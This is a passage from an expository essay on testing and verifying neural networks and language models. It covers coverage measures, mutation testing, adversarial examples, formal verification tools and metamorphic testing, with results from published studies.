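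A third kind of experiment involves retraining, which is how developers repair networks. A test suite with high coverage might therefore be useful as training data even if it is poor at detecting faults. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each one with three methods and retrained it on the results, which gave them 100 networks in all. They compared eight coverage measures with two estimates of how well a network resists small changes to its input. They found little correlation and concluded that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness.

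All of this work relies heavily on adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults. Developers care about many other faults, such as a classifier misreading ordinary signs in rain because of a mistake in the training code. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis using all the inputs that a network got wrong, including unaltered ones, and the neuron-based measures again generally had weak correlations at best. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that nobody has a good collection of real network faults to compare the measures against.

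### A measure without thresholds

Kim and colleagues' paper is about Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023 in response to many of these problems. Yuan and colleagues objected that a threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output and that counting neurons one by one leaves out how they work together. They set out eight requirements for a good measure, including that the tester should not have to choose any settings, and Neural Coverage was the only measure to meet all eight.

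Neural Coverage uses the variance of each neuron's output, which is the average squared distance from its mean. It also uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which reflects how much their outputs rise and fall together. For a layer of *m* neurons, the tester adds the absolute values of all the variances and covariances and divides by *m*<sup>2</sup>. The network's score is the sum over its layers, and it is high when the outputs are widely spread.

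Adding tests can lower the variance score. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output is +10 on one test and −10 on another. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. If we add two tests on which the output is +5 and −5, the mean is still 0, but the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, so it is at least as thorough, but its score is more than a third lower.

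Yuan and colleagues had seen this problem and suggested counting a new test only if it raises the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the +10 and −10 tests come first, the score is 100 and the other two have no effect. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added, because all four tests count. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test sets 20 times for three image classifiers and two datasets, and the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

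Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total Neural Coverage score in every case, so a measure meant to reflect all the layers mostly reflected one. Because the score has no maximum, a developer can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Simple thresholds are crude, but they avoid these problems because a neuron that one test has activated stays counted whatever later tests do. Kim and colleagues accept that Neural Coverage may still help guide a tool that generates tests, and they consider that part of the original study well designed.

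Kim and colleagues' most interesting objection applies to the whole literature. They think Yuan and colleagues were confused to assume that a suite of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than an ordinary suite because it reveals more faults. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a crash normally has lower coverage than a broad suite that finds nothing. In their view, a suite made up entirely of highly unusual inputs should likewise have low coverage. If they are right, the lack of correlation in the earlier experiments is weaker evidence against neuron coverage than it first appears, because a good measure of breadth need not rise with the share of adversarial inputs. But anyone who defends coverage this way must give some other reason to believe that a suite with high coverage makes a network safer to use.

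### Coverage inside language models

Researchers have only recently tried these measures on language models, which are much larger networks. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Li and colleagues tested four models with between 125 million and 27 billion weights, starting with 1,500 ordinary questions. Adding 500 paraphrases of those questions raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.16% in the models' attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Adding 500 jailbreak prompts, written to get a model to produce harmful content that its developers tried to prevent, raised it by 15.23%.

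Zhou and colleagues regard this as a success, because a good measure should ignore repetition and react to attacks. They used activation patterns to build a detector that told jailbreak prompts from normal ones with 93.61% accuracy. But jailbreak prompts are also unusual as text, often containing elaborate templates and instructions that no ordinary question has, and the experiment does not separate the effect of unusual text from the effect of harmful content. The detector may well be useful, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone has tested the model.

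They also had to set the activation threshold by hand for each model, at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50, so scores from different models can't be compared. K-multisection and boundary coverage require each neuron's range of outputs over the training data. Recording the internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, so they could not feasibly collect these ranges for a model's whole training set.

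*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. Starting with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly, the researchers made two altered versions of the set. In the first, a small change to each text left the model's answer the same, such as "How" misspelled as "Htow". In the second, a similar change to each text made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" misspelled as "medicwne". If coverage responds to errors, the second version should add noticeably more coverage than the first.

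The harmful changes raised coverage hardly more than the harmless ones did. For the type of model that most chatbots use, the harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 0.216 and the harmful ones by 0.221. Across all the measures and models, the wrong answers added only about 0.32% extra coverage. Nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new. This also makes the earlier jailbreak result harder to interpret, although jailbreak prompts differ from ordinary questions by far more than a misspelling.

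The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues took a tenth of a test suite and added slightly altered copies to make a new suite that was at least as large as the original but much more repetitive. The coverage measures ranked the suites in the expected order in 44 of 56 cases. Neural Coverage accounted for many of the failures, as did neuron coverage at low thresholds, where scores are often too close to the maximum to change. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already activated every neuron the researchers counted in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

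Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the generation of test inputs, and the results were less discouraging than those for images. Random changes to texts produced 1,589 wrong answers in 10,000 attempts. Keeping the changed texts that raised neuron coverage and altering them further produced 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance. Using neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage together produced 2,045, an increase too large to easily attribute to chance.

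The gain of about 29% over random changes is worthwhile if the extra computing is quick. It took roughly four and a half minutes for the classification tasks but more than two hours for summarising and translation. An attack method that uses the network's own calculations to search directly for wrong answers would be a fairer comparison than random changes, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which coverage often did worse than such methods.

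The largest model in this study had about seven billion weights, which is small by the standards of late 2026. Ren and colleagues note that the cost of most measures grows with the number of neurons and layers. No one outside the company that built a closed model can compute these measures, because doing so requires access to the model's internals.

### What code coverage still offers

A defender of neuron coverage could reply that code coverage has the same weakness. Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their findings with those of Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes, who reported in 2014 that ordinary code coverage did not correlate with defect detection. High coverage is poor evidence of good tests in both cases, as the door function showed.

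But the list of lines that no test ran is more useful than the percentage in a code coverage report. If no test of the door function runs the line that sets the command to "open", the tests provide no evidence about that line, however many of them passed. The tester can read the line, see that only a speed of 0 at a platform will reach it, look up the required answer and write the missing test. If the tester finds that no input can reach the line, the programmer can delete it. Testers can take the same steps with the code around an agent's model.

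Unlike a line of code, a neuron can count as uncovered even though the tests have exercised it. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron whose output never exceeds 0.7 is uncovered, but it still passes its output to the next layer and helps determine the answer. Only a neuron whose output stays at zero is much like a line that never ran, and with a threshold of 0, a hundred ordinary pictures leave few neurons uncovered.

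A tester can see from an unexecuted line of code which test to write next, but usually can't from an inactive neuron. A search tool may find an input that activates the neuron, but no one wrote a requirement for that neuron. The tester still doesn't know the right answer for that input, or whether a car would ever encounter such an image. Pei and colleagues themselves note that one can't always match a neuron to a particular feature, such as a nose.

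### Covering the inputs or planting faults

If coverage is best at detecting variety, it may be simpler to measure the variety of the inputs directly. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, published by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa in 2023. It uses a network trained to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and approximately rebuild the picture from them. The tester treats these numbers as features and checks how many combinations of their values the test suite includes, much as one might check that a car has been tested in rain, in darkness, and in both together. According to Kim and colleagues, the score correlates strongly with finding faults.

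The method does not depend on the network under test, so developers can keep the same measure when they replace the network. However, it is limited by the data that the compressing network learned from. If those pictures contain no snow, none of the numbers is likely to represent snow, and a test suite without snow could still score 100%.

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the features. Kim and colleagues tried another measure, which groups similar inputs and counts how many groups the tests reach. The measure sorted a standard set of 10,000 pictures into 40 groups, so 40 well-chosen pictures would reach every group, though few people would consider that enough to certify a classifier.

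Mutation testing comes closer to what testers want to know because it measures whether the tests would detect a fault, not just which parts they reach. The tester plants faults in a program, one at a time, and calls each faulty version a mutant. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test exposes it. The three faulty versions of the door function were mutants. The first three tests killed two of them, for a mutation score of 67%, and the fourth test raised the score to 100%. MC/DC was 100% both times, so only the mutation score showed that the first three tests had missed a fault.

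For networks, a tool called DeepCrime plants mistakes that developers commonly make when they write and configure training programs. Kim and colleagues used it to create 101 mutants of an image classifier. The standard test set killed, or detected, 44 of them. They then altered the test pictures to bring them closer to the point where the classifier would change its answer, without reaching it, and the altered set killed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such a set must be weaker than the standard one, because the original network gets none of its pictures wrong. The result refutes that as a general rule, though a difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered pictures are better. The standard test set also missed more than half of the planted mistakes, which is a more serious concern for anyone relying on it.

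It is harder to tell whether a suite has killed a mutant here than it was for the doors. Training usually begins with random weights, so two networks trained by the same correct program will give different answers for a few pictures. One changed answer is therefore not enough, and the tester has to look for a difference larger than the normal variation between training runs. Some planted mistakes may also be harmless, and failing to kill those is not a flaw in the suite.

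The amount of training required is a bigger obstacle. A mistake in a training program has no effect until somebody trains a network with it, so 101 mutants need at least 101 training runs. This is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. A developer could damage the finished weights instead, which takes much less computation, but random damage may not resemble any mistake a person would make or any fault training would produce. Even on a small network, a high mutation score only shows that the tests can detect mistakes like the planted ones.

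## What can be tested or proved when the requirement is precise?

Coverage and mutation scores measure a test suite's effect on the program, but testers usually choose the tests by reading the specification. The established techniques for doing this rely on programs treating similar inputs in the same way, which training does not guarantee for a network. A passed test therefore supports a narrower conclusion about a network than about a conventional program, and some researchers try to prove properties of networks instead.

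### Choosing tests from a specification

The most basic technique is to group inputs that the specification treats alike into equivalence classes, as with the train doors. Impossible speeds such as −1 and 301 form further classes, and anyone who tries to write a test for them will notice that the specification doesn't say what to do if the speed sensor is faulty.

Boundary-value testing adds inputs on either side of each dividing line, such as the 1 km/h test that exposed the last faulty version of the door function. Combination testing looks for faults that appear only when several conditions coincide. If a program has four settings with three possible values each, trying every combination takes 81 tests, but nine well-chosen tests include every pair of values for every two settings. (There are 54 such pairs, and each test includes six.) Those nine tests will trigger any fault that depends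 on only one or two settings.

These techniques save work by letting one test represent many inputs, which is valid only if the program handles all of those inputs alike. A conventional program can break this assumption, like the one that misbehaves on a single number, but somebody has to write an extra branch for that, and a reviewer can find the branch by reading the code or a coverage report.

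A tester could divide traffic-sign pictures into classes by weather, light and the condition of the sign. This exposes gaps in the test suite, such as a lack of snowy pictures taken at night. But the network did not learn from the tester's list, so a correct answer on one snowy stop sign doesn't show that it will recognize the others. The tester needs many pictures from each class, and the result is an error rate for that class.

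Boundary-value testing is even harder to apply to a neural network. The network has boundaries where a slight change to a picture changes the label the network assigns, but nobody chose where to put them and no specification lists them.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples show how badly the assumption can fail, because the alterations are sometimes too small for people to see, as Huang and colleagues point out. A simplified classifier helps explain why such small changes can cause misclassification.

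Suppose the classifier calculates a score for "stop" by multiplying each of a picture's 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each) by a weight and adding the results. The colour values run from 0 to 255, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Most people wouldn't notice if each colour value changed by 2. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 1. If every change lowers the score, the effects add up and the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 2, or about 61.

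A real network is more complicated than one sum, but for small changes it often behaves much like one. An attacker with access to the weights can use calculus to find whether to raise or lower each colour value.

Testing a thousand random variations of a photograph cannot show that a network treats all such pictures alike. Even if the network labels them all "stop", it could misread another picture that is just as close to the original but lies in a direction that random changes almost never take.

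Adversarial examples are mainly a danger where somebody might make them on purpose. Rain and sensor noise are unlikely to line up with thousands of weights by accident, so the existence of these examples doesn't mean that the classifier will often fail on the road. They matter for ordinary testing because they show that two pictures won't necessarily get the same answer just because they are similar.

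### What an accuracy threshold leaves open

Developers who can't write a rule for every picture can still set a precise requirement for a whole set, such as at least 99% correct answers on 10,000 labelled pictures. Anyone can check this requirement, but if only 100 of the pictures show stop signs, a network could meet it and still misread every stop sign.

Separate thresholds for each type of sign would catch that network. Developers could also set thresholds for each type of sign in each kind of weather, but each group would then contain fewer pictures. They would also have to think of every distinction that matters.

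Meeting a threshold also doesn't show what the network does with pictures unlike those in the test set. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are kept back for testing.

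In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same code and data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The researchers then gave them stress tests, such as artificially pixelated or blurred pictures, and accuracy varied much more between the classifiers on some of these tests.

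They found similar differences outside standard image benchmarks. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease performed about equally on images like those in the training data, but their performance differed on images from a camera type missing from that data.

Suppose developers train two networks to recognise stop signs. In the training and test pictures, every stop sign is red and eight-sided, and no other sign is either. One network may learn to rely on colour and the other on shape, and both will identify every test sign correctly. Their answers may differ on a stop sign whose red has faded. The developers specified neither rule, and their accuracy requirement allows both.

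Developers can add faded signs, new cameras and other stresses to the requirements, which works for the stresses they anticipate. Training several networks and comparing them can also reveal that the requirements leave some behavior unspecified, though it won't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

### How to prove a property of a network

A proof needs a mathematical description of the inputs that it covers. Most requirements that network verification tools handle have this form:

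```
for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y
```

For local robustness, *X* contains every picture within a chosen distance of one photograph, and *Y* contains every output in which "stop" has the highest score.

The method is easiest to follow on a network with one input and two units:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),   for x between 0 and 2
```

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose the requirement is that *f*(*x*) never exceeds 1.5. Testing *x* = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 1 and 1, which all meet the requirement, but *f*(*x*) could still exceed 1.5 between those points.

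The simplest way to cover every value is interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges instead of single numbers. If *x* is between 0 and 2, ReLU(*x*) is also between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2, so *f*(*x*) must lie in [−1, 2].

This is true but too weak to prove the requirement. The upper bound of 2 combines the first unit's value at *x* = 2 with the second unit's value at *x* = 1 or below, and no single input produces both.

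A tool can improve the result by splitting the region at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on:

| Region | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 1) | Interval bounds on *f* | Formula for *f* | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | Changes at *x* = 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | *x* | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 | 1 |

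After splitting, the interval bounds for the second half still reach 2, so splitting alone does not prove the requirement. But neither unit switches on or off within a half, so each half has a single formula. If the tool tracks the formula as well as the ranges, the two *x*'s in the second half cancel and leave exactly 1. The two halves together then give the exact range, [0, 1], which proves the requirement.

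The number of possible splits can grow very quickly, because a network with *n* such units has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of units switched on and off. A tool rarely has to examine them all, because most units do not switch within a small region. Even so, Huang and colleagues note that simple input-output properties can be NP-hard to verify, so in practice no known method is fast in every case.

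### From collision avoidance to larger networks

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in *Reluplex* (2017). The system used 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network received five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five pieces of advice, such as turning hard left or doing nothing. One requirement was that the network must not advise that the way was clear if the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved that several such requirements held and found a counterexample to another.

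*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 main-track problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and refuting it in 1,182. It combines splitting with bounds that keep track of formulas, as in the small example.

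The competition's networks had between 100 and 138 million parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), compared with about 13,000 for each collision-avoidance network. A developer can now expect a useful answer for some networks large enough to do real work. Three of the competition's networks read traffic signs, and the largest had 1.7 million parameters.

The 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concerned the same sentence classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, while only 18 concerned the network with 138 million. A deliberately simple tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline solved 46%. Other problems were hard by design. One set of 60 included 18 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The 94% is therefore good evidence of what the tools can do, but it doesn't predict their success on a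 developer's own network. Even the largest network in the competition had about one-fiftieth as many parameters as a language model with seven billion.

Verification tools are programs too, so they can have bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool in fourth place, one for the winner and none for the runner-up. The runner-up's developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

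These figures partly address Littlewood and Strigini's complaint that nobody recorded how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. They are incomplete because a false proof in the competition is usually discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

### Requirements that nobody can write as ranges

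The collision-avoidance networks suit this method unusually well because each input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of angles and speeds. No similar ranges of pixel values describe every picture of a stop sign, so developers usually prove robustness around particular photographs.

Such a proof covers more pictures than any test suite could try. If each of the 3,072 colour values can stay the same or move up or down by one level, there are up to 3<sup>3,072</sup> variations, a number with more than 1,400 digits. But they would all look like the same photograph to a person, and the proof wouldn't cover the same sign under snow or from another angle.

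A robustness proof also shows only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A network that labels every input "stop" is perfectly robust. If a network mislabels the original photograph, the proof may show that it mislabels every variation too.

Text raises the same problem. The competition's sentence classifier receives each sentence as 30 numbers, and a proof covers ranges of those numbers. Someone still has to check which sentences fall within the ranges and whether they mean what the developer intended. Companies often write their requirements for LLM agents as ordinary sentences, which these tools can't use directly.

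Stating a requirement and proving that a system meets it are separate problems. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) lists "specifiability" and "verifiability" as two of the seven main challenges in certifying learned components. The working group behind the paper included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. Faster tools would help with verifiability, but they would not help an engineer define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

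### When the computer does different arithmetic

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic, the two-unit network's output *f*(*x*) is 1 for every *x* above 1. For an input of 100,000,000, the network should subtract 99,999,999 from 100,000,000. A computer using the common 32-bit number format can't represent 99,999,999, so it rounds that number to 100,000,000 and returns 0. A proof that *f*(*x*) is 1 for every *x* above 1 would be correct for the formula but not for the program.

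Errors in a real network are usually much smaller, but they can matter when two labels have almost equal scores. The result may also depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

Ladner and colleagues had to write competition rules to handle small numerical errors. They ran each counterexample a tool claimed through one fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool received full points, but the organisers did not use the result to overturn another tool's proof. Two tools could therefore give opposite answers to a borderline problem and both score. At least one competitor, PyRAT, is designed to account for rounding on ordinary processors.

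Delseny and colleagues excluded rounding effects and other implementation questions from their analysis, but anyone who relies on a proof has to account for them. Developers often store weights at lower precision before release to save memory, and a proof about the original weights does not automatically apply to the lower-precision ones.

### Proofs about conventional code

Proof has recently become much more practical for code that people write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company, working with a firm called Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about twenty person-years.

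Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project avoided writing a specification for each library. Many libraries already come with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. The process works as follows:

1. Software compiles the library and its fuzz test into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. It combines this program with a mathematical model of the processor and operating system to generate a precise statement that the program never crashes.
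3. Claude writes a proof of the statement, and a separate program called Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version.

The project covered 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs. Each proof applies to every input smaller than 64 megabytes. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it, because Rocq accepts only valid steps. People still have to trust Rocq itself, the statement it checked, and the model of the computer.

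The assumptions behind a proof can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, an operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the mathematical model of the processor that the proof relied on.

Lim and colleagues are more concerned about the statements being proved. A fuzz test normally uses a library in one fixed way, so a proof based on it covers only that use. In their example, the fuzz test for a library that reads data in pieces opens a source, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this never crashes. But if another program opens a 64-byte source and reads 40 bytes twice, the library copies 40 bytes on the second read when only 24 remain, and runs 16 bytes past the end.

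This example shows that a library can be unsafe even if the proof about its fuzz test is correct. They wrote the library as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that any of the 123 libraries has such a bug. Lim and colleagues propose test programs that can turn their input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. They have published such programs for 29 libraries but expect proofs about them to be harder because the number of calls is no longer fixed.

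Even with this limitation, conventional code has an advantage over networks, because "never crash" is a precise requirement that makes sense for almost any program, whatever its purpose. Developers could prove that the library that decodes a car camera's pictures and the code that runs the sign classifier never crash. But the code can run without crashing whether the classifier's weights come from training or from a random number generator, so the proof would not show that the classifier recognises a stop sign.

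## Can relations between outputs replace known correct answers?

Nobody can write a rule that gives the right label for every picture of a traffic sign, but most people would agree that adding light fog to a picture of a stop sign shouldn't change its label to a speed limit. The bank's rule about applicants whose income falls also concerns only how two outputs must relate. Such checks can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer, but they can't show that a system is correct, and they raise many false alarms on language models.

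### Testing a sine function without a table

A metamorphic relation is a relation that must hold between the outputs of several related inputs, whatever the correct individual outputs are. The usual illustration is a program that calculates sines. For every *x*,

```
sin(π − x) = sin x
```

A tester can use this relation as follows:

1. Choose a source input, such as *x* = 1, and run the program. It returns 0.842.
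2. Transform the source input into a follow-up input, here π − 1, or about 2.142.
3. Run the program on the follow-up input. It returns 0.880.
4. Check the relation. Apart from rounding, the two outputs should be equal. They aren't, so the program is faulty.

A program would return these numbers if it added only the first three terms of the infinite series for the sine, *x* − *x*<sup>3</sup>/6 + *x*<sup>5</sup>/120. This sum becomes less accurate as *x* grows. The tester has found the fault without looking up any sine values, but doesn't yet know which output is further from the correct value.

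Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the method as a way to learn more from tests that pass. In one of their examples, a program correctly solved a system of three linear equations, and substituting the solution back into the equations confirmed it. They then swapped the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, and the program reported that there was none. The program had a mistake that did not affect the first answer, so checking that answer more carefully would not have revealed it.

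### Early uses on learned systems

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the idea to three networks that steer a car from camera pictures. The networks had come second, third and sixth in a competition held by Udacity, an online school. Tian and colleagues altered ordinary road pictures, for example by blurring or brightening them or by adding artificial rain or fog. The obvious relation is that the steering angle should stay the same. But a car can safely follow a road at slightly different angles, so they allowed a margin:

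```
(h − a)² ≤ λ · E
```

Here *h* is the human driver's angle for the original picture, *a* is the network's angle for the altered picture, and *E* is the network's average squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses λ. For one of the networks, *E* was 0.06, with angles scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. If λ is 5, that network's angle can differ from the driver's by up to about 14 degrees before the test fails.

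With that setting, Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 errors, 130 of which they judged to be false alarms after checking by hand. The total is a poor measure of how often such networks fail, because a single network in fog accounted for 4,112 of the errors, and raising λ to 10 would have reduced the errors in rain from 741 to 63. The altered pictures were still useful for repair. Retraining one network on some of the rainy and foggy pictures cut its average squared error on other foggy pictures from 0.18 to 0.10.

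The formula also contains a known answer, the human driver's angle, so the relation did not replace labels in this experiment. It extended each label to new pictures, which meant people did not have to label every foggy version separately.

A 2018 test of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, needed no labels. A laser scanner records the positions of points around the car. Apollo discards those outside the road area, and a neural network then looks for cars, pedestrians and other obstacles among the rest. A few extra points far from the road, which an insect might cause, should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear.

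The researchers added random points outside the road area to recorded scans and compared the number of obstacles that Apollo reported before and after:

| Points added to each scan | Scans tested | Scans in which Apollo reported fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

A scan normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was small. In one case, ten extra points made the software miss a pedestrian it had previously detected. Baidu's team confirmed the error. This result is more convincing than the one for steering, because the relation follows from Baidu's own description of its software and has no error margin to dispute. The test may have missed some failures, since the number of detected obstacles stays the same if the software misses a real one and reports a false one. Zhang, Towey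 and colleagues later found, in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023), that changes in brightness also made Apollo's camera-based obstacle detection inconsistent.

For language, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities that a system needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. Tests of a program that rates hotel reviews might look like this:

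| Type of test | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food was not good." | The rating is negative |
| Invariance | Change "our hotel in Leeds" to "our hotel in York" | The rating stays the same |
| Directional expectation | Add "The room was filthy." | The rating does not become more positive |

Only the last two types use metamorphic relations. A minimum functionality test has a known answer. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) traces this type of test to unit tests, the small tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code.

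A team responsible for a commercial review-rating model had already tested it extensively, but found new bugs when they used CheckList. In a second study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. CheckList evidently helps people think of tests, but these studies don't show how much of the benefit comes from checking relations between outputs and how much comes from having a list of abilities to work through.

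### A large study of language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, examined 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks. Most require the output to stay the same when, for example, someone misspells a word, swaps in a synonym or adds an irrelevant sentence. Others require it to change, as when someone adds "not".

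They implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two people or things are related. They took 1,000 inputs for each task from existing labelled collections. They ran about 561,000 test groups, each with a source input and its follow-up inputs.

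The models tested were GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, a modified version of the open model Mixtral. On average, 18% of the test groups violated their relation, with rates of 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. The rate varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

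Because the inputs had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's answer to each source input was right:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of the groups, and the relations flagged only about a quarter of those groups overall and about one in eight in question answering. A model that misunderstands a passage will often misunderstand a reworded version in the same way. Relations are therefore a poor substitute for labels where labels exist.

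The best argument for using relations alongside labelled tests is the 11% of groups in which the model answered the source input correctly but its answer to the altered input broke the relation. A labelled test of the source input would have passed in these groups. Some of the violations point to real mistakes that the labelled test could not find, and others are false alarms.

To estimate how many alarms were false, the researchers drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation. They divided more than 900 of them among three authors, who compared the inputs and outputs and judged 62% to be real faults. The sample gives rare and common kinds of violation equal weight, so multiplying the 62% by the 18% would not give an overall rate of real faults. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) add in *LLMORPH*, the paper describing their testing tool, that the share of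 false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

Because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, Cho and colleagues reran each of 99,099 violating groups nine times. Only 28% violated the relation in all ten runs, and 62% did so in at least six. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That is fair for an average over half a million groups, but a developer who changes something after seeing one violation and then sees the test pass will often have fixed nothing. The researchers did not rerun the groups that passed, so we don't know how many of those would have failed on another run.

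### Newer studies and agents

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies published up to April 2026, 70 of which used relations to test language models or systems built on them. In one of these studies, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their answers to yes-or-no questions after small changes in wording, in some settings more than 30% of the time. Neither model is much newer than those in the large study, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

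Researchers have started to test LLM agents by comparing what the agents did instead of what they wrote. Zheng and colleagues describe a benchmark called ReliabilityBench, which treats two runs as equivalent if they leave the agent's environment in the same final state. For the refund agent, a tester could reword a complaint and check that the same customer still receives the same amount. The tester could also check that sending the same complaint twice doesn't produce two payments. Both relations can be checked by comparing payment records, without having to decide whether two differently worded messages mean the same thing.

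Relations between outputs can also reveal inefficient plans. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of agents that plan actions in a simulated environment. The researchers changed details such as positions and scenes, and counted a violation when the agent found a more efficient plan in the changed version than in the original. Both plans would have passed an ordinary test of whether the agent completed the task.

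Zheng and colleagues judge that work on agents is still fragmented and mostly covers single exchanges or superficial changes of wording. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) also lists relations for agents as an unsolved problem. One candidate relation is that changing the order in which a system calls several agents should not change the final answer, but this holds only under well-defined conditions. The order does matter, for example, if one agent issues a refund and another checks whether the customer is entitled to it.

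### How a useless system can pass

A program that rates every review as positive passes every invariance test because its output never changes. The same is true of the network that labels every picture "stop".

The problem goes beyond programs that give only one answer. Suppose a classifier *f* satisfies an invariance relation, so *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for a picture *x* and its foggy version *x*′. Let *g* be any rule that replaces labels with other labels, such as one that swaps "stop" and "speed limit 50". Then

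```
if f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′))
```

A sign classifier whose stop sign and speed limit labels have been swapped passes every invariance test that the original passes, so no number of these tests can distinguish a good classifier from one that always confuses the two signs.

Adding other kinds of relation helps. For instance, a program that returns exactly twice the correct sine satisfies sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. It fails a second relation,

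```
(sin x)² + (sin(π/2 − x))² = 1
```

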